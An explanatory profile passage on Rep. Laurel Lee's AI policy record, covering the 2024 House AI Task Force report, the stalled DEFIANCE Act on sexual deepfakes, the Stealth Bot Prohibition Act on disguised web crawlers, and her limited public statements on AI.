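Lee was one of the 24 members of the House AI Task Force, which studied artificial intelligence from February to December 2024. Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set it up and appointed twelve members each. They wanted people with AI expertise from the committees most concerned with the subject, according to Johnson's office (2024). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, was the chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had studied computer science, was the co-chair.

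Johnson's office did not explain individual choices. Lee had no obvious background in AI, so Johnson most likely chose her because her committees' work included copyright, elections and cybersecurity. Four of his twelve appointees were from Florida. *Rep. Laurel Lee appointed to U.S. House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence*, from Lee's campaign, listed deepfakes, misinformation and job losses among the topics the group would study, but included no comment from Lee.

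The task force held hearings and roundtables and heard from more than 100 experts, including engineers, academics, officials and business leaders. Its job was to advise the standing committees, which, unlike the task force, could amend bills and send them to the House floor.

### The December 2024 report

The task force delivered its report to Johnson and Jeffries on December 17, 2024. The report had 15 chapters, 66 key findings and 89 recommendations. In general, the members preferred to let existing agencies handle AI in the industries they already regulated, an approach that DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) emphasizes.

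Many of the recommendations were broad, probably because 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats had to agree on them. Johnson and Jeffries had said at the start that they wanted bipartisan policy proposals, but Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat on the task force, said the resulting document was not meant to set out specific legislation (Rep. Clarke's office, 2024).

The chapter closest to Lee's later work covers content authenticity, meaning how people can tell whether an image, recording or text is genuine. The task force found no single technical solution. Developers can hide a watermark in what their models produce, or attach a record of where a file came from, but people can often remove both. The members recommended that Congress focus on demonstrable harms rather than speculative ones, check how far existing laws cover them, and make sure victims have the tools they need.

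The task force's report had no separate chapter on elections, the subject Lee knew best. One chapter covered preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The task force took no side on whether Congress should preempt state AI laws, but it explained that Congress can override some state rules and leave others in place. It also recommended a study of the AI regulations that already apply in each industry.

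The members published the report jointly, so it is not possible to tell which passages Lee influenced.

Some biographies still say that Lee "serves" on the task force, which appears to be out of date. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) treats the report as final and says that it fulfilled the group's purpose, although Lieu called it "only the first step," according to a release from Hakeem Jeffries's office, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). Johnson and Jeffries do not seem to have renewed the task force when the 119th Congress began in January 2025. Two of its members, Anna Eshoo and Michelle Steel, left the House that month.

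### The DEFIANCE Act

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, also served on the task force. She and Lee introduced the DEFIANCE Act in the House on May 21, 2025, alongside a Senate version from Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican.

The bill is about sexually explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. It would let the person shown sue in federal court. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a site that tracks where members of Congress stand on bills, the possible defendants are people who knowingly did one of four things:

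- made the deepfake;
- shared it;
- asked for it and received it;
- kept it, intending to share it.

The person suing would have to prove that they had not consented, and that the defendant knew this or recklessly ignored it. Labeling the image as fake would not be a defense.

A successful plaintiff could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. These fixed sums matter because humiliation and a damaged reputation are hard to value in money. A plaintiff who could prove a larger loss could claim that instead, along with any profit the defendant had made. Courts could also award punitive damages and legal fees, and order the defendant to delete the images.

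Victims would have ten years to sue from when they discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later. They could ask to use a pseudonym, since a lawsuit under their own name might draw more attention to the images.

Much of this builds on a right to sue over real intimate images, which Congress created in 2022 when it renewed the Violence Against Women Act. Lee had worked with that law as a federal prosecutor.

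The DEFIANCE Act is easy to confuse with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed two days before Lee and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill. The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including deepfakes. The maximum prison sentence is generally two years if the victim is an adult and three if a child. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. But victims cannot sue for damages under it and must rely on a prosecutor to bring a criminal case. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue, and would also cover some people who made or requested a deepfake but never published it.

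Supporters of the bill include OpenAI and RAINN, an organization against sexual violence. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, argues that the bill would not discourage lawful speech because it targets the people who make and spread the images, not platforms. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected in June 2024 that an earlier version was too broad and could lead to many lawsuits against platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes.

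The requirement that a defendant acted knowingly addresses part of Lummis's objection, and federal law already protects platforms from most civil suits over what their users post. That protection may not apply to a company whose own AI model produced the image, because the company helped to create it, but a victim would still have to show that the company knew what it was making. Lummis did not block the bill later, when the Senate passed it by unanimous consent in July 2024 and again on January 13, 2026, although a single senator could have stopped it either time.

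The right to sue would still be of limited use to some victims. They would have to find out who made or shared the image, and that person might be abroad or unable to pay.

### Why the House has not voted

The House received the Senate bill on January 13, 2026, and has held it "at the desk" since, according to The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*. This means the House has not sent it to a committee, and Republican leaders could bring it directly to the floor. If the House passed the Senate's text unchanged, the bill would go to the president.

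Later that month, Lee and Ocasio-Cortez held a press conference with media personality Paris Hilton to ask Johnson for a vote. "For too long, our laws have lagged behind this technology," Lee said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paris Hilton teams up with AOC*.

By July the bill had nearly 60 House cosponsors from both parties but still no vote. Four people who had worked closely on it told Politico that Republican leaders were holding it back so that Ocasio-Cortez, a possible 2028 presidential candidate, could not claim a victory. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) summarized the Politico story. Ocasio-Cortez gave much the same explanation in an interview a week later, DeFrank reported in *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (2026).

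Jim Jordan, whose Judiciary Committee handles the House version of the bill, called it a "very important piece of legislation." He said, "We're talking to Laurel about it," but acknowledged that the committee had no action planned. Lee told Politico she had "growing concern" about the delay. Asked about the Ocasio-Cortez explanation, she did not endorse it outright, but said it should not be "a barrier to us getting a vote."

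The explanation is plausible but unproven. The four people were anonymous and wanted the bill to pass, and no Republican leader has confirmed their account. But Republican leaders do not seem to have given a different reason, and a substantive objection seems unlikely because every Republican senator had let the bill through.

On November 17, 2026, Hilton held another news conference at the Capitol with Ocasio-Cortez, which Williams photographed for *An act of DEFIANCE* (2026). The bill was still stalled, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Hilton said that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online. She met Johnson the same day and said afterward that the meeting had gone very well, according to TMZ's *Paris Hilton Meets with House Speaker Mike Johnson* (2026). She did not report any promise of a vote.

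The House had still not voted on the bill by December 2, according to Semblen. If it does not vote before this Congress ends, supporters will have to start again, as the campaign group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* The Senate would then need to pass the bill a third time. But the new Democratic majority would control the House schedule and would have no reason to deny Ocasio-Cortez a win.

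### Hidden web crawlers and digital evidence

Lee introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act on July 23, 2026, with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who had also been on the task force, and Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican. The bill concerns web crawlers, automated programs that visit websites and copy what they find. Search engines use them to build indexes, and AI companies use them to collect training material and look up answers for users.

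A crawler normally identifies itself with a short line of text called a user-agent string, which a site can use to decide whether to let it in. This doesn't work if the crawler gives a false name or is disguised as a person using an ordinary browser.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) would prohibit two uses of bots. The first is using a bot that hides its identity or purpose in a way that is reasonably likely to damage or burden a website's technical or commercial operation. The second is intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI, whether or not it causes harm.

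The bill's first prohibition is narrower than the one Rep. Laurel Lee's office described in *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026). According to the release, crawlers would have to identify themselves and disclose their purpose. Under the bill's text, a crawler that failed to do so would violate the first prohibition only if it was also likely to burden the site. But the term "commercial operation" could be read broadly. For example, a newspaper might argue that a bot burdens its business by feeding an AI service that lets readers get the news without visiting the paper's site.

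The definition of a bot also includes AI agents, which browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. An agent that shops or books travel through an ordinary browser might therefore have to identify itself to every site it visits. The text does not specify how the rules would apply when a person has asked the agent to act for them.

The maximum penalty would be $53,000 for each violation. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could sue, but website owners could not sue under the bill. AI companies would not have to ask permission or pay. A crawler that disclosed it was collecting training data would comply, and the website owner would then have to decide whether to block it.

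The bill's main supporters are publishers, including The New York Times, News Corp, Condé Nast and Lee's local newspaper, the Tampa Bay Times. Their trade association, the News/Media Alliance, wrote the bill, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets 'Bad Bots' That Scrape Websites Without Permission*. Trade groups often draft legislation, but the alliance's role helps to explain why the bill treats burdens on a site's business as seriously as technical damage.

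Critics have concentrated on a similar bill in New York. EFF, a digital rights group, joined other organizations in asking the governor to reject it. They argued that forcing every crawler to disclose its identity and purpose would threaten privacy and free expression on the open web. They also objected to letting media companies obtain subpoenas to unmask anonymous traffic. Only part of this criticism applies to Lee's bill, which has no such subpoena power and whose first prohibition applies only where a burden on the site is likely. Researchers and journalists who collect data without identifying themselves could still have reason to worry.

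The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill to Energy and Commerce, where Lee sits.

Her Safe Cloud Storage Act has gone further, passing the House on September 16, 2026. According to Lee's office, it is meant to modernize how police and prosecutors store and process digital evidence in child sexual exploitation cases. These cases can involve enormous numbers of images and videos, and cloud companies have reason to be wary of holding them, even for the police, because possessing such material is normally a crime. The bill is more closely related to Lee's work as a prosecutor than to AI policy.

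### What she has said about AI

Lee's public comments on AI are mostly about particular abuses. When she introduced the Stealth Bot bill, she said that innovation must come with "transparency and accountability," and she has argued for the DEFIANCE Act on the grounds that victims need a clear legal remedy. She does not appear to have taken a public position on the larger risks that some researchers warn about, such as people losing control of very capable AI systems.

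She also seems to have said little about AI in elections, which is surprising for a former chief election officer who chairs the Subcommittee on Elections. Her bills on voter eligibility and mail ballots do not cover deepfakes of candidates or AI-generated messages to voters.

Her position on federal preemption is also unclear. In May 2025 she voted for Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed 215–214. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. It came from the Energy and Commerce Committee, which had approved its part of the bill on a party-line vote. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, and in July Lee voted for the final bill without it.

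Those votes are very weak evidence of her view of the provision, since she supported the package both with and without it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the first version and later said she had not known the provision was there. Lee does not appear to have said publicly whether federal law should override state AI laws.

Her own bills preserve some state authority. The DEFIANCE Act would keep state laws that protect victims at least as well as it does, and the Stealth Bot bill would preserve other state remedies and let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. But such clauses are common in narrow bills, and a member can support them while still wanting a single national standard for AI developers.
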